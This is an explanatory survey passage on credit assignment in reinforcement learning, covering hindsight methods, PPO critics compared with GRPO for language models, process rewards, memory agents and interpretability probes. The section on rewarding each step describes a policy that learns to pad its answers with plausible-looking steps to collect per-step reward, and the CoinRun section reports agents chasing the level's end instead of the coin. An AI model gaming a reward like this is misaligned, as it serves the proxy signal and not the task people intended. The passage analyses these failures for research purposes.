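Our agent takes the key half the time, so π = 0.5. It takes the key and succeeds in 40% of runs, and it succeeds in 45% overall. The probability that it took the key, given success, is therefore 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.889. The credit factor for taking the key in a successful run is

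1 − 0.5 / 0.889 = 0.4375.

To get the credit for a run, we multiply the factor by the return, which gives 0.4375 after a success and 0 after a failure. With the key, the agent succeeds 80% of the time, so the average credit is 0.8 × 0.4375 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.35. This equals the advantage, and Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general.

| Run | Monte Carlo update | Hindsight credit |
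|---|---|---|
| Key, reward | +0.55 | +0.4375 |
| Key, no reward | −0.45 | 0 |
| No key, reward | +0.55 | −3.5 |
| No key, no reward | −0.45 | 0 |

Both columns average to +0.35 for taking the key and −0.35 for leaving it. In the lucky run, where the agent left the key and still won, Monte Carlo learning encourages leaving the key, whereas hindsight credit discourages it because success is evidence that an agent probably had the key. Hindsight credit also gives the apple actions zero in every run, not just on average.

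The hindsight credit for a single run depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. Scoring success as 0 and failure as −1 would not change anything important about the task, but taking the key would then get 0 after a success and +1.75 after a failure. The average would still be 0.35, so only the average reliably measures what the action contributed.

Harutyunyan and colleagues checked their estimates against a known answer, which few researchers did for the other designs. In a short chain of states, the agent can take a shortcut to the goal at any point. They calculated the shortcut's advantage exactly and compared it with estimates from 1,000 rollouts of a fixed policy. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, the hindsight estimates were more accurate than the ordinary ones. One reason is that a version of the hindsight formula can update every action from every run,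 including actions the agent did not take. But all their tasks were small, and they left larger networks and environments to later work.

### Why rare actions cause trouble

That version of the formula estimates the value of an action by averaging

(h / π) × return

over all runs. Suppose the agent has learned to take the key 99% of the time and succeeds in 79.3% of its runs. The probability that it left the key, given success, is about 0.0013. The ratio for leaving the key is then 0.0013 / 0.01 = 0.126, and 0.126 × 0.793 gives the correct value of 0.10.

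If the classifier's output is too high by one percentage point, dividing by a small probability magnifies that error a hundredfold. The ratio becomes 1.126, and the estimated value of leaving the key rises to 0.89, above the 0.80 for taking it. The estimates would then rank the two actions in the wrong order, even though the classifier's accuracy would look excellent.

The correct probabilities also change as the agent learns. When the agent took the key half the time, the correct probability that it had taken the key, given a success, was 0.889. If the agent now takes the key 99% of the time but the classifier still gives 0.889, the credit factor becomes 1 − 0.99 / 0.889 = −0.11, which would discourage the agent from taking the key. For this reason, researchers usually train these classifiers only on the latest runs and can't reuse older data.

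*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open problem, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) proposes a more stable way to estimate the ratio. In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2026), Ramesh, He and colleagues start the classifier from the policy's current probabilities and have it learn only a correction. Without evidence, the ratio is 1, so the action gets no credit. This is safer for rare actions but may miss one that was decisive. Ramesh and colleagues think inaccurate hindsight models may still be the main obstacle to using these methods more widely.

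### Asking whether the reward would have come anyway

Harutyunyan and colleagues' method can also use a later state instead of the return as the outcome, but this has a weakness when later states reveal the earlier action. If the agent can see the key in its hand, the probability that it took the key is 1, so the ratio is 2 for taking it and 0 for leaving it. Every apple the agent then collects counts in favour of taking the key. These errors cancel over many runs, but they bring back the noise of Monte Carlo learning.

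*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the later reward as the outcome, in a method called COCOA. The agent is equally likely to get an apple with or without the key, so picking up the key gets no credit for the apple's reward. It gets a lot of credit for the reward at the door, which is much more likely with the key.

Ramesh and colleagues tested COCOA in 2026 on a version of the umbrella task. They gave it exact hindsight probabilities to rule out classifier error, but it still learned slowly. The first choice in this task changes the final reward by 0.04, while random rewards along the way have a standard deviation of about 0.7 per run. COCOA applies the hindsight ratio only to later rewards and handles the current step's reward by plain Monte Carlo, so random rewards keep adding noise to its policy updates.

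Their fix applies the ratio to the current reward as well. In a one-step task with two actions and exact hindsight, this reduced the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. It also did better than COCOA with learned classifiers when the delay was long and the rewards were noisy. Ordinary actor–critic methods were still preferable when useful feedback came soon after the action, and COCOA had the lower variance in one case they constructed. This is a fairly demanding test of someone else's method, although the testers were also proposing a replacement. They measured how quickly the agent came to prefer the right first action and did not inspect the credit at each step.

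*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removes luck by comparing the return with a baseline that takes into account what later happened, as long as this contains no information about the agent's action. Suppose, as before, that a random number decides whether the door opens. Below 0.1 it opens for anyone, from 0.1 to 0.8 it opens only for an agent with the key, and above 0.8 it stays shut. If we knew the number, the baseline would be 1, 0.5 and 0 in these three cases. Taking the key would get credit of 0, +0.5 and 0, which averages to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

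If the baseline also included whether the agent had the key, it would predict every return exactly and the key would get no credit. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates the condition with the extreme case where the hindsight information is the action itself, which rules out every other action. In practice the agent never observes the random number, so a network has to extract the luck from the trajectory without including information about the action. If some of that information remains in what the network extracts, the action gets less credit.

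Li and colleagues object that none of these earlier methods defines its counterfactuals in an explicit causal model. In their tests, Shapley credit matched the known causes of the reward, but that match depends on the baseline policy they choose.

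## Do the critics used to train language models credit the right steps?

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses simpler credit rules than these. The model writes an answer, and a program checks it and assigns an outcome reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Each token counts as an action, so training has to turn one number into thousands of advantage estimates. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) does this with a critic, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does it without one.

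### From one reward to thousands of tokens

Engineers usually build a PPO critic from a copy of the language model, replacing the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Training moves the critic's estimate at every token in an answer towards the same target, the answer's final reward, but the critic can still learn different values for different tokens because some openings lead to correct answers more often than others. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic has to keep learning throughout training because it estimates the success rate of the current policy, which keeps changing.

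PPO combines the critic's TD errors, written δ, into an advantage estimate for the token at step *t*:

advantage = δ(t) + λ δ(t + 1) + λ² δ(t + 2) + …

With λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in the critic's estimate across that token. With λ = 1 and no discounting, all the estimates in between cancel, which leaves

advantage = R − V(t),

where R is the final reward and V(t) is the critic's estimate just before the token. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried settings from 0.95 to 1 on mathematics problems and found that 1 worked best.

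GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and gives every token in answer *i* the same advantage:

advantage = (R(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct answer gets +1.73, and every token in an incorrect one gets −0.58. A related method, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

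Suppose a model starts a problem with a 50% chance of solving it and fails after four steps. The first step is a good plan that raises the chance to 90%, the second is routine and leaves it there, the third is a mistake that cuts it to 10%, and the fourth states a wrong answer. Suppose also that half the answers in the GRPO group were correct.

| Step | Chance of success | True advantage | PPO, exact critic, λ = 1 | GRPO, before division |
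|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Routine step | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Mistake | 0.9 → 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 → 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

With λ = 0 and an exact critic, PPO would reproduce the true advantages. With λ = 1, PPO makes the same update as Monte Carlo learning, which discourages the good plan in this run but gives it the correct advantage of +0.4 on average.

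### Comparing critics with rollouts

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic of a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics. They took the average of 256 rollouts as the true value at each step, and counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. Their own rollout-based estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time.

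They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest true value. For most of training, it did so little more often than the one time in five expected from guessing. Noise in the 256-rollout values used as the reference is probably not the main reason, because estimates from a few rollouts reliably identified the step that those values ranked highest.

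By the usual measure of quality, this critic looked healthy. Its explained variance, which is

1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true values),

was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. A critic can score this well by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose true values have a variance of 0.09 between problems and 0.01 between steps of the same problem. A critic that knows the average for each problem and nothing about the steps has an explained variance of 1 − 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.90.

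The critic's errors also grew as an answer went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorised familiar openings and could not generalise to later steps, which vary more. Solutions often go wrong in these later steps.

*Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports a less discouraging result for an ordinary PPO critic. Near the end of an answer, the critic ranked pairs of states correctly about 78% of the time. When it had to pick the best of several states from different answers to the same question, it scored 15% on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect choice scores 100%. A redesigned critic scored 94% on the first test and 50% on the second. But states from different answers may share little text, so a critic can do well here by detecting that an answer has already failed, without identifying the step that ruined it.

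### Does the estimate move in the right direction?

A critic that had registered the step would lower its estimate there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested this at five points in the training of a model with 8 billion weights. At each point, the model answered 64 problems eight times each. The researchers stopped every answer at nine places, from 10% to 90% of its length, and estimated the success rate at each place from up to 128 rollouts. They then checked whether the critic's estimate rose and fell with the success rate.

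The PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first point and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, the model correctly derived sin² *x* = 0 but then wrongly concluded that *x* = 0 was the only solution. The success rate fell by 0.992 from before that claim to after it, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Noisy rollouts depress such scores. With 128 rollouts at each place and a success rate near one half, the measured change has a standard error of about 0.06. If the true change is 0.02, the measured change has the wrong sign about 37% of the time, and a perfect critic would score only 63%. In general, if a share *e* of the measured signs is wrong at random, a critic that is truly right with probability *a* scores

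a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

Random noise pulls every score towards 50% but can't push one past it, so it doesn't explain a score of 45.91%. A steady drift in the critic's estimates could explain it. If the estimates always fell as the answer got longer, whatever the model wrote, the critic would score 46% whenever 46% of the measured changes were downward.

Wang and colleagues also froze the policy and trained several critics on it, to separate the critic's faults from those of a changing policy. They reported scores for all nonzero measured changes and, separately, for only those larger than one standard error.

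| Critic | All changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared-error loss | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy loss | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| Redesigned, cross-entropy loss | 52.71% | 53.94% |

The filter barely raises the standard critics' measured accuracy. It is lenient, because where nothing really changed, about a third of measured changes would still exceed one standard error. But label noise can't explain the standard critic's low accuracy. By the formula above, its true accuracy would be about 52% if 20% of the signs that passed the filter were wrong, and about 56% if 40% were wrong. The same assumptions give 57% and 70% for the redesigned critic, so its true accuracy is much less certain. Its lead over the standard critic with the same loss is about 2.2 standard errors without the filter and 2.6 with it, if we treat the two estimates as independent.

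These percentages give a change of 0.01 the same weight as a change of 0.99, and a rise and a fall within the same tenth of an answer can cancel out. A test limited to large drops, such as the one at the false claim about *x*, would better show whether critics detect serious mistakes.

### A critic that adds up evidence

The redesigned critic does not estimate each value from scratch. It outputs an adjustment at every token and adds the adjustments together. The idea comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds of success after a token as

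odds after = odds before × P(token | success) / P(token | failure).

We can check this on the agent that takes the key half the time. Its odds of success at the start are 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. It takes the key in 88.9% of the runs that succeed and 18.2% of those that fail, a ratio of 4.89. After it takes the key, its odds are 0.82 × 4.89 = 4, a probability of 0.80. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the critic can keep a running total and convert it to a probability at each token. Training still uses only the final outcomes, and as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, nothing guarantees that the learned adjustments match the true ratios.

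When they trained policies with this critic, its directional accuracy on its own policy's answers was 3.9 to 6.8 points higher than the PPO critic's at the last four measurements in training. They also report that the sign of the advantage agreed with a rollout-based reference 15 to 20 points more often, but this larger gain is weak evidence about credit because of how the agreement is measured.

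With λ = 1, the reference advantage is the final reward minus the measured success rate. For a correct answer this is positive or zero, and for an incorrect one it is negative or zero, so any critic whose estimates stay between 0 and 1 automatically gets the sign right unless the reference is exactly zero. The reference is zero when every rollout from a place ends the way the original answer did, and there almost any estimate counts as wrong. The policy trained with ordinary PPO seems to have produced more such places, since fewer of its intervals showed any measured change. That gap almost matches the reported gain:

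| Training step | Gap in share of intervals with a measured change | Gain in advantage sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 18.9 | 19.4 |

Most of the gain may therefore come from a difference between the two policies. The comparison with a frozen policy is better evidence because it avoids this problem, though the improvement in that comparison is small.

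### Why the policy improves anyway

PPO has trained many capable language models even with critics that barely predict whether an unfinished answer will turn out correct, because PPO does not require an accurate critic when λ = 1.

The critic's estimate is then a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the final reward before it adjusts the policy. Suppose the baseline b(s) depends on the state *s* but not on the token *a* that the model chooses there. Its average contribution to the update of a weight *w* is

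Σ π(a | s) × b(s) × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w,

where the sum covers every possible token. Since π × ∂ log π / ∂w is the same as ∂π / ∂w, this equals

b(s) × Σ ∂π(a | s) / ∂w = b(s) × ∂(Σ π(a | s)) / ∂w = b(s) × ∂(1) / ∂w = 0.

The probabilities of all the tokens always add up to 1, so pushing all of them up or down by the same amount has no overall effect. The baseline could be an exact value, a constant or a random number drawn before the token, and the average update would be the same. (PPO's limits on the size of each update, and its repeated use of the same answers, make this only approximately true in practice.)

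A poor baseline does make the updates noisier. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average squared size of R − b is

p(1 − p) + (p − b)².

For *p* = 0.9, the noise is 0.09 with an exact baseline and 0.45 with a baseline of 0.3, so averaging it out takes roughly five times as many answers in the second case.

GRPO's group mean is also a baseline, but it includes the answer's own reward. Including that reward only shrinks each update, by one-eighth in a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, but it does not favour one step of an answer over another.

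A bad critic adds variance when λ = 1, and it also adds bias when λ is below 1. The advantage then includes the critic's estimate after the token, which depends on the token, so the critic's errors don't cancel. With λ = 0, the false claim about *x* = 0 would get an advantage of +0.036 instead of −0.992. Training would encourage the claim every time it appeared, and more data would not help. Even with λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.006 for a token written 100 tokens earlier, so almost all the credit for early tokens in a long answer comes from the critic.

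### How equal credit cancels

GRPO can work for the same reason that crediting every apple action can, which is that the credit for irrelevant steps cancels out over many runs. Suppose a model opens with either "Let's see" or "First", which has no effect on what follows. It then picks the right method or the wrong one, and this choice decides the reward. Each option has probability one half, so the average reward is 0.5.

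| Answer | Share of answers | Credit for the opening | Credit for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's see", right method | 25% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "Let's see", wrong method | 25% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "First", right method | 25% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "First", wrong method | 25% | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both steps get the same credit within each answer. Averaged across answers, though, each step's credit equals its true advantage. "Let's see" averages zero because it gets +0.5 as often as −0.5, while the right method averages +0.5 because it gets +0.5 every time.

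The cancellation is imperfect in a finite sample. Over 100 answers that open with "Let's see", the average credit for that opening has a standard error of 0.05. That is small next to the useful push of 0.5, but a long answer contains many such choices. The random pushes from a thousand independent choices would have a combined size of about √1000 × 0.05 = 1.6, three times the useful push. A method that credits every token equally therefore needs more samples as answers get longer.

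Kazemnejad and colleagues' training results fit this account. Their method takes the difference between two rollout averages as the advantage of a step. It reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates for the larger of two models and 9 times fewer for the smaller one. Including the time spent on rollouts, it was about 1.5 times faster for the larger model and 3 times faster for the smaller. They attribute this to better credit assignment, since the two methods differ only in how they estimate values. Their explanation is fair if credit assignment includes removing noise. But their method also replaces the single outcome of an answer with an average over several, which would make it less noisy than PPO even if PPO had a perfect critic. So we can't tell from this result how much of PPO's disadvantage came from its critic's mistakes.

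### Critics that reason first

A standard critic reads an unfinished answer and produces its estimate in one pass. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this may not be enough computation, because judging whether a solution will succeed can require many steps of reasoning. Their argument relies on complexity-theory results about the hardest cases, and they acknowledge a gap between theory and practice. They also found that standard critics with 14 billion weights were no more accurate than those with 0.6 billion, and that results at every size varied sharply between random seeds.

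Their alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the size of the model under evaluation and its recent average reward. The critic itself learns by reinforcement, with a reward of

1 − (outcome − estimate)²,

which is highest on average when the estimate equals the true probability of success.

Shan and colleagues tested both kinds of critic on choosing the best of several candidate steps, again with rollouts as the reference:

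| Candidates | Guessing | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

This directly tests whether the critic prefers the right step. The generative critic is clearly better, but it still fails to identify the best of eight candidates two times in three. One limitation is that the score is coarse, so it would often stay the same after a step that raises the chance of success from 0.52 to 0.54.

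General ability does not make a language model a good critic. When Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to estimate success rates, its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a critic they trained from a much weaker model. GPT-5 may recognise a correct step, but a step's value also depends on what the model that wrote it will do next. A sound algebraic approach can have a low value if the model usually makes a mistake in the algebra.

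### Higher scores without much better credit

The generative critic raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.39% with a standard critic to 51.90%. GRPO, which uses no critic, scored 50.22%. Wang and colleagues report a much larger improvement, from 37.5% to 45.9% on seven benchmarks, although their critic showed a less clear improvement in credit assignment. In their comparison with a frozen policy, it was only two points better at predicting the direction of change.

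The baselines may be part of the reason. Both groups trained the same starting model and tested on the MATH-500 benchmark. Shan and colleagues' policy scored 87.5% with a standard critic, while Wang and colleagues' policies scored 78.8% with ordinary PPO and 85.4% with the new critic. We can't compare these scores closely because the training data and test settings differed, but a weak baseline leaves more room to improve for any reason.

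Training can also improve because it becomes more stable. Wang and colleagues found that changing only a standard critic's loss, from squared error to cross-entropy, improved the policy somewhat but barely changed directional accuracy when the policy was frozen. Their full method also produced smaller updates and kept the policy's choices varied for longer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that PPO scored lower on average than a method that reads values from the policy's own internal states, and suggests that PPO's critic may lag behind the changing policy. One could test this explanation by freezing the policy, continuing to train the critic, and measuring whether its estimates improve.

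### Rewarding each step

Another approach is to train a process reward model, which scores every step of an answer, and add its scores to the reward. Developers train these models on labels from people or from rollouts. Shan and colleagues point out that a critic used as a baseline leaves the average update unchanged even if it is wrong, while a process reward changes what the policy learns to do.

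Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and each step that looks correct earns 0.1. An answer with five good steps and the right result earns 1.5, while one with twenty plausible steps and the wrong result earns 2. A policy that learns to pad its answers, like the agent that kicks the door, has correctly identified which actions earn the reward, but the reward itself is wrong.

Even accurate correctness scores do not measure credit. The routine step in the four-step example is correct and would get a high score, but its advantage is zero. A slip that the model always notices and repairs would get a low score, although it does not change the chance of success. Labels from rollouts come closer to measuring credit, because the success rate after a step estimates value, and the difference between two such estimates is an estimate of advantage. But this advantage is specific to the policy that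 produced the rollouts. If an older policy succeeded 30% of the time from a certain step and the current one succeeds 90% of the time, a fixed reward model trained on the older policy's rollouts will still give the step a low score.

Zhang is as cautious about step scores as about critics' estimates. In Zhang's audit of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models, 32 proposed mechanisms for handling the lack of a reliable way to verify intermediate steps. The ranking test for critics would also work for step scores. An experimenter could sample several next steps from one point, generate rollouts from each, and see whether the reward model gives its highest score to the step with the highest success rate. Checking whether the policy's final accuracy improves can't replace this test, because extra rewards may help simply by arriving more often.

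### Agents with many turns and a memory

A difficult mathematics answer may run to 30,000 tokens. According to Zhang, language-model agents that browse websites or edit software often produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 turns or more. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. At these lengths, GRPO has far more irrelevant updates to average out, and each task takes too much computation to repeat thousands of times.

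A critic's task is also harder here because it must estimate the chance of success from a conversation that may not show the state of the files or websites the agent has changed. It must also evaluate very different kinds of action, such as searching, sending a message and deleting a file, and assign credit first to the right turn and then to the right tokens within it.

Memory adds a further difficulty, because what an agent writes down in one session affects every later one. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to keep notes on conversations of up to 32 sessions and rewards it for answering questions from those notes. Suppose that in the first session one run saves a user's allergy and another does not. In the second session, both correctly save the user's new address. If a final question concerns the allergy, GRPO will encourage saving the address in the run that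 saved the allergy and discourage it in the other.

Yan and colleagues describe such credit as noisy or biased. For ordinary GRPO with a single final reward, the baseline derivation suggests that the problem is mostly noise, because the group average does not depend on what the agent does in the second session. Over enough runs, saving the address would get the correct credit on average. But when each run covers dozens of sessions, training may never include enough runs.

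Their method reduces this noise in two ways. It scores each session only on questions whose evidence appeared in that session. For some sessions, it also restores the memory saved just before the session, reruns the session several times, and compares the results. This is close to the restored-state comparison that Zhang recommends, since every rerun starts with the same notes. But the method scores each rerun immediately after the session, so the rerun can't show whether a later session will overwrite a useful note.

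Scoring sessions separately can also penalize the wrong one. If the agent stores a fact in session 2 and deletes it in session 5, failing a question about that fact lowers the score of session 2. Session 5 gets no penalty in the full run or the reruns, because the question isn't assigned to it.

Replacing the method with ordinary GRPO lowered the word-overlap score of the agent's answers from 49.67 to 46.62 and raised the share of required evidence missing from its notes from 6.7% to 10.2%. When Yan and colleagues instead removed the gradual increase in the number of sessions during training, the answer score fell to 24.12. These figures all measure how well the agent did its task. To test the credit itself, an experimenter could use rollouts to measure the effect of undoing a single memory operation and compare it with the advantage that training assigned to that operation.

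## What do a network's internal activations show?

A critic's value estimate is an output, so we can compare it directly with rollouts. But many agents have no critic after training, and a language model may contain information about its chances of success that never appears in its answers. To look for this information, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. A large language model produces thousands of activations per layer for every token.

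Suppose our agent has taken the key and is now among the apples. We could make three claims about its activations:

- **We can decode the value.** The activations are enough to tell us whether the agent's chance at the door is 0.80 or 0.10.
- **The network uses the value.** If we change the activations that carry it, the agent acts differently.
- **The network links the value to the pickup.** Something in the activations marks taking the key, and no other past action, as the reason for the 0.80.

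Only the last claim is about credit. A driver can read a fuel gauge, and act on it, without knowing who filled the tank.

A trained agent may not need its activations to link outcomes with the earlier actions that caused them. Training assigns credit by changing the weights, and if the task then stays the same, the finished agent only has to act. It needs the link if it keeps learning while its weights are fixed, as a language model does when it learns from examples in a prompt. If we find no such link in a game-playing agent, that doesn't show that its training credited the wrong actions.

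### What a probe can find

A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind is a weighted sum,

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are activations and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b. To probe our agent for value, we would record its activations in the apple room, use rollouts to estimate its chance of success in each run, fit the probe to some of the runs and test it on the others.

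If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, but perhaps only because the input did. When the agent can see the key in its hand, a probe trained on the raw image could also distinguish 0.80 from 0.10. In a study of an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, linear probes on the activations accurately predicted which achievement the agent would complete next and which item it would gather or craft. Probes trained on the raw observations did about as well. When the researchers pushed the activations in the directions the probes had found, the agent did not switch to other goals.

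A more complex probe can also compute a quantity that the network never computes. If the activations contain the agent's position and whether it has the key, a probe with enough layers could calculate the discounted value from those two facts. A linear probe is less able to do this, so its success is better evidence that the network computed the value.

### Tracing a value estimate in CoinRun

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect one of the network's outputs. Researchers often calculate it from derivatives, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel or an activation changed slightly. Attribution, a related method, estimates how much each part contributed to the output.

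In 2020, researchers used attribution to study an agent that plays CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoids enemies and buzzsaws, and gets its only reward when it collects a coin. The researchers trained it with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its network outputs a policy and a value, which here is an estimate of the time-discounted chance of collecting the coin.

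"Understanding RL Vision" traced a CoinRun agent's value estimate back to a hidden layer and grouped that layer's activations into features. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or enemies. Tracing the estimate this way also explained some of its errors. In one run, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved shape in the background looked like a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw.

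To check that the network used these features, the researchers edited its weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When the researchers instead left the weights alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. By this measure, the edit removed only about 39% of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws.

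This is strong evidence that the agent uses what the maps show, but it can't show that the agent connects an outcome with an earlier action. The network has no memory and receives one image at a time, so its activations can't contain any trace of an earlier action unless the image still shows that action's effect.

The researchers also trained a network on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, apparently because the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The network completed almost every level it had trained on but fewer than two-thirds of new ones. A probe could decode a fairly accurate value from such a network on the training levels, but that value would mostly reflect the number of steps left.

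### The coin or the end of the level

CoinRun normally places the coin at the end of the level. Researchers trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

In training, touching the coin and reaching the end always happened together, so it was impossible to tell from the rewards which one mattered. Moving the coin separates the two events. Touching the coin then has a contrast of 1 (ignoring discounting), and reaching the end without touching it earns no reward.

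The two studies used different networks, so their results don't contradict each other. But the later result limits what we can conclude from an attribution map that highlights the coin. The coin may raise the value estimate only because it marks the end of the level. The weight edits don't rule this out, because they removed hazards, not the coin. The policy and the value estimate are also separate outputs, so one could respond to the coin while the other responds to the end of the level.

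We could test the value estimate by putting the coin halfway through a level and letting the agent run past it. If the agent can no longer get back to the coin, its true chance of reward is zero. An estimate that keeps rising as the agent approaches the end would be tied to reaching the end of the level rather than to getting the coin.

### When the value depends on the scoreboard

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example of a value estimate that depends on the wrong thing. The agents learned to play the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots from a gopher. The farmer earns a reward of 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for hitting the gopher, and the network estimates the future return from each kind of reward separately.

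In a scene where the agent had just filled a hole, the saliency map for the hole-filling estimate focused on the scoreboard. The score rises because the agent earned a reward, and changing the digits would not earn it another. Lu and colleagues call this a causal fallacy that puts the effect before the cause. They also trained a version of the network to predict the immediate reward, and the map for that prediction focused on more relevant areas, including the farmer's body, but was still imprecise.

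A value estimate that relies on the displayed score might still be accurate, because a high score can show that the game has been going on for a while, which may help to predict how much more the agent will earn. Comparing the estimate with rollouts would then reveal nothing wrong. We could test how much the network relies on the scoreboard by changing only the displayed digits and measuring how much the estimate changes.

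The same kind of test has produced evidence against an explanation based on saliency maps. In the game Breakout, a ball can get behind a wall of bricks through a tunnel. Saliency maps highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that agents had learned to aim for it. But Lu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the highlighting disappeared after researchers mirrored the nearby bricks.

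### Features that match TD errors

In a language model, one activation often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts the activations h into a set of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and then reconstructs h from those features. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × total feature activity,

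where β sets how strongly it discourages active features. Researchers don't tell the autoencoder what to look for. They examine the features afterwards, and can switch one off by setting it to zero, reconstructing the activations and letting the model continue from there.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) used this method on Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could learn about a task only from the prompt.

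In the Two-Step Task used by Demircan and colleagues, the model chooses left or right to reach one of two states, gets no reward, and then chooses again to receive one. The first choice therefore affects reward only through the state it leads to. The researchers ran 100 experiments of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. The model often learned the best policy, while a smaller version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance. A Q-learning model, which uses TD errors to learn action values, predicted the larger model's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards.

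Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each of the model's 80 blocks (layers) and compared the features with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model. The best-matching feature, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when the model received an unexpected reward or reached an unexpected state, including in versions of the task where the rules changed partway through. When the researchers switched this feature off, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with TD errors did not make its choices less like Q-learning. Setting the best-matching feature to −10 also weakened the correlations with TD errors and action values in later blocks.

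The intervention shows that the model uses the feature, but it is less clear that the feature serves as a TD error. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, so switching the feature off may also remove other information. The comparison with the least correlated feature is a fairly weak test, because that feature may have nothing to do with the task. A stronger test would use an equally active feature that tracks something else the model needs, such as the state it has just reached.

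In the second task, the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones, so it was not simply copying a sequence. When Demircan and colleagues switched off four features from different blocks, each correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or higher, the predictions became clearly worse. Switching off features with low correlations made little difference. But the model was following another agent's learning and received no reward for its own actions.

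The third task had no rewards. The model was given a random walk through a network of connected points and had to predict the next point, which it did almost perfectly after about 100 moves. Demircan and colleagues again found features that correlated strongly with TD errors, this time errors in predicting which points the walk would visit later. TD-like features in a language model may therefore be part of a more general ability to predict sequences.

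Even a feature that tracked TD error perfectly would not show whether the model credits delayed rewards to the right actions. It would show that expectations changed at the current step, and one-step TD learning passes such a change back only one step per episode. The model could learn the best policy in the Two-Step Task this way without ever linking a particular reward to the first choice that led to it.

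### A few neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that a language model's information about its chances of success is concentrated in fewer than 1% of its neurons. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's activations. They call neurons that predict value "value neurons" and neurons that predict TD errors "dopamine neurons". These names describe a computational analogy, not a biological match.

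One method for finding value neurons trains a probe with one hidden layer on the model's activations at each token of its answers. The probe minimises the sum of squared temporal-difference (TD) errors, with the outcome reward as the last target. The method then ranks the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on each one, removes the lowest-ranked, and checks whether the probe still works. The probe differs from a separately trained critic because training it leaves the language model unchanged.

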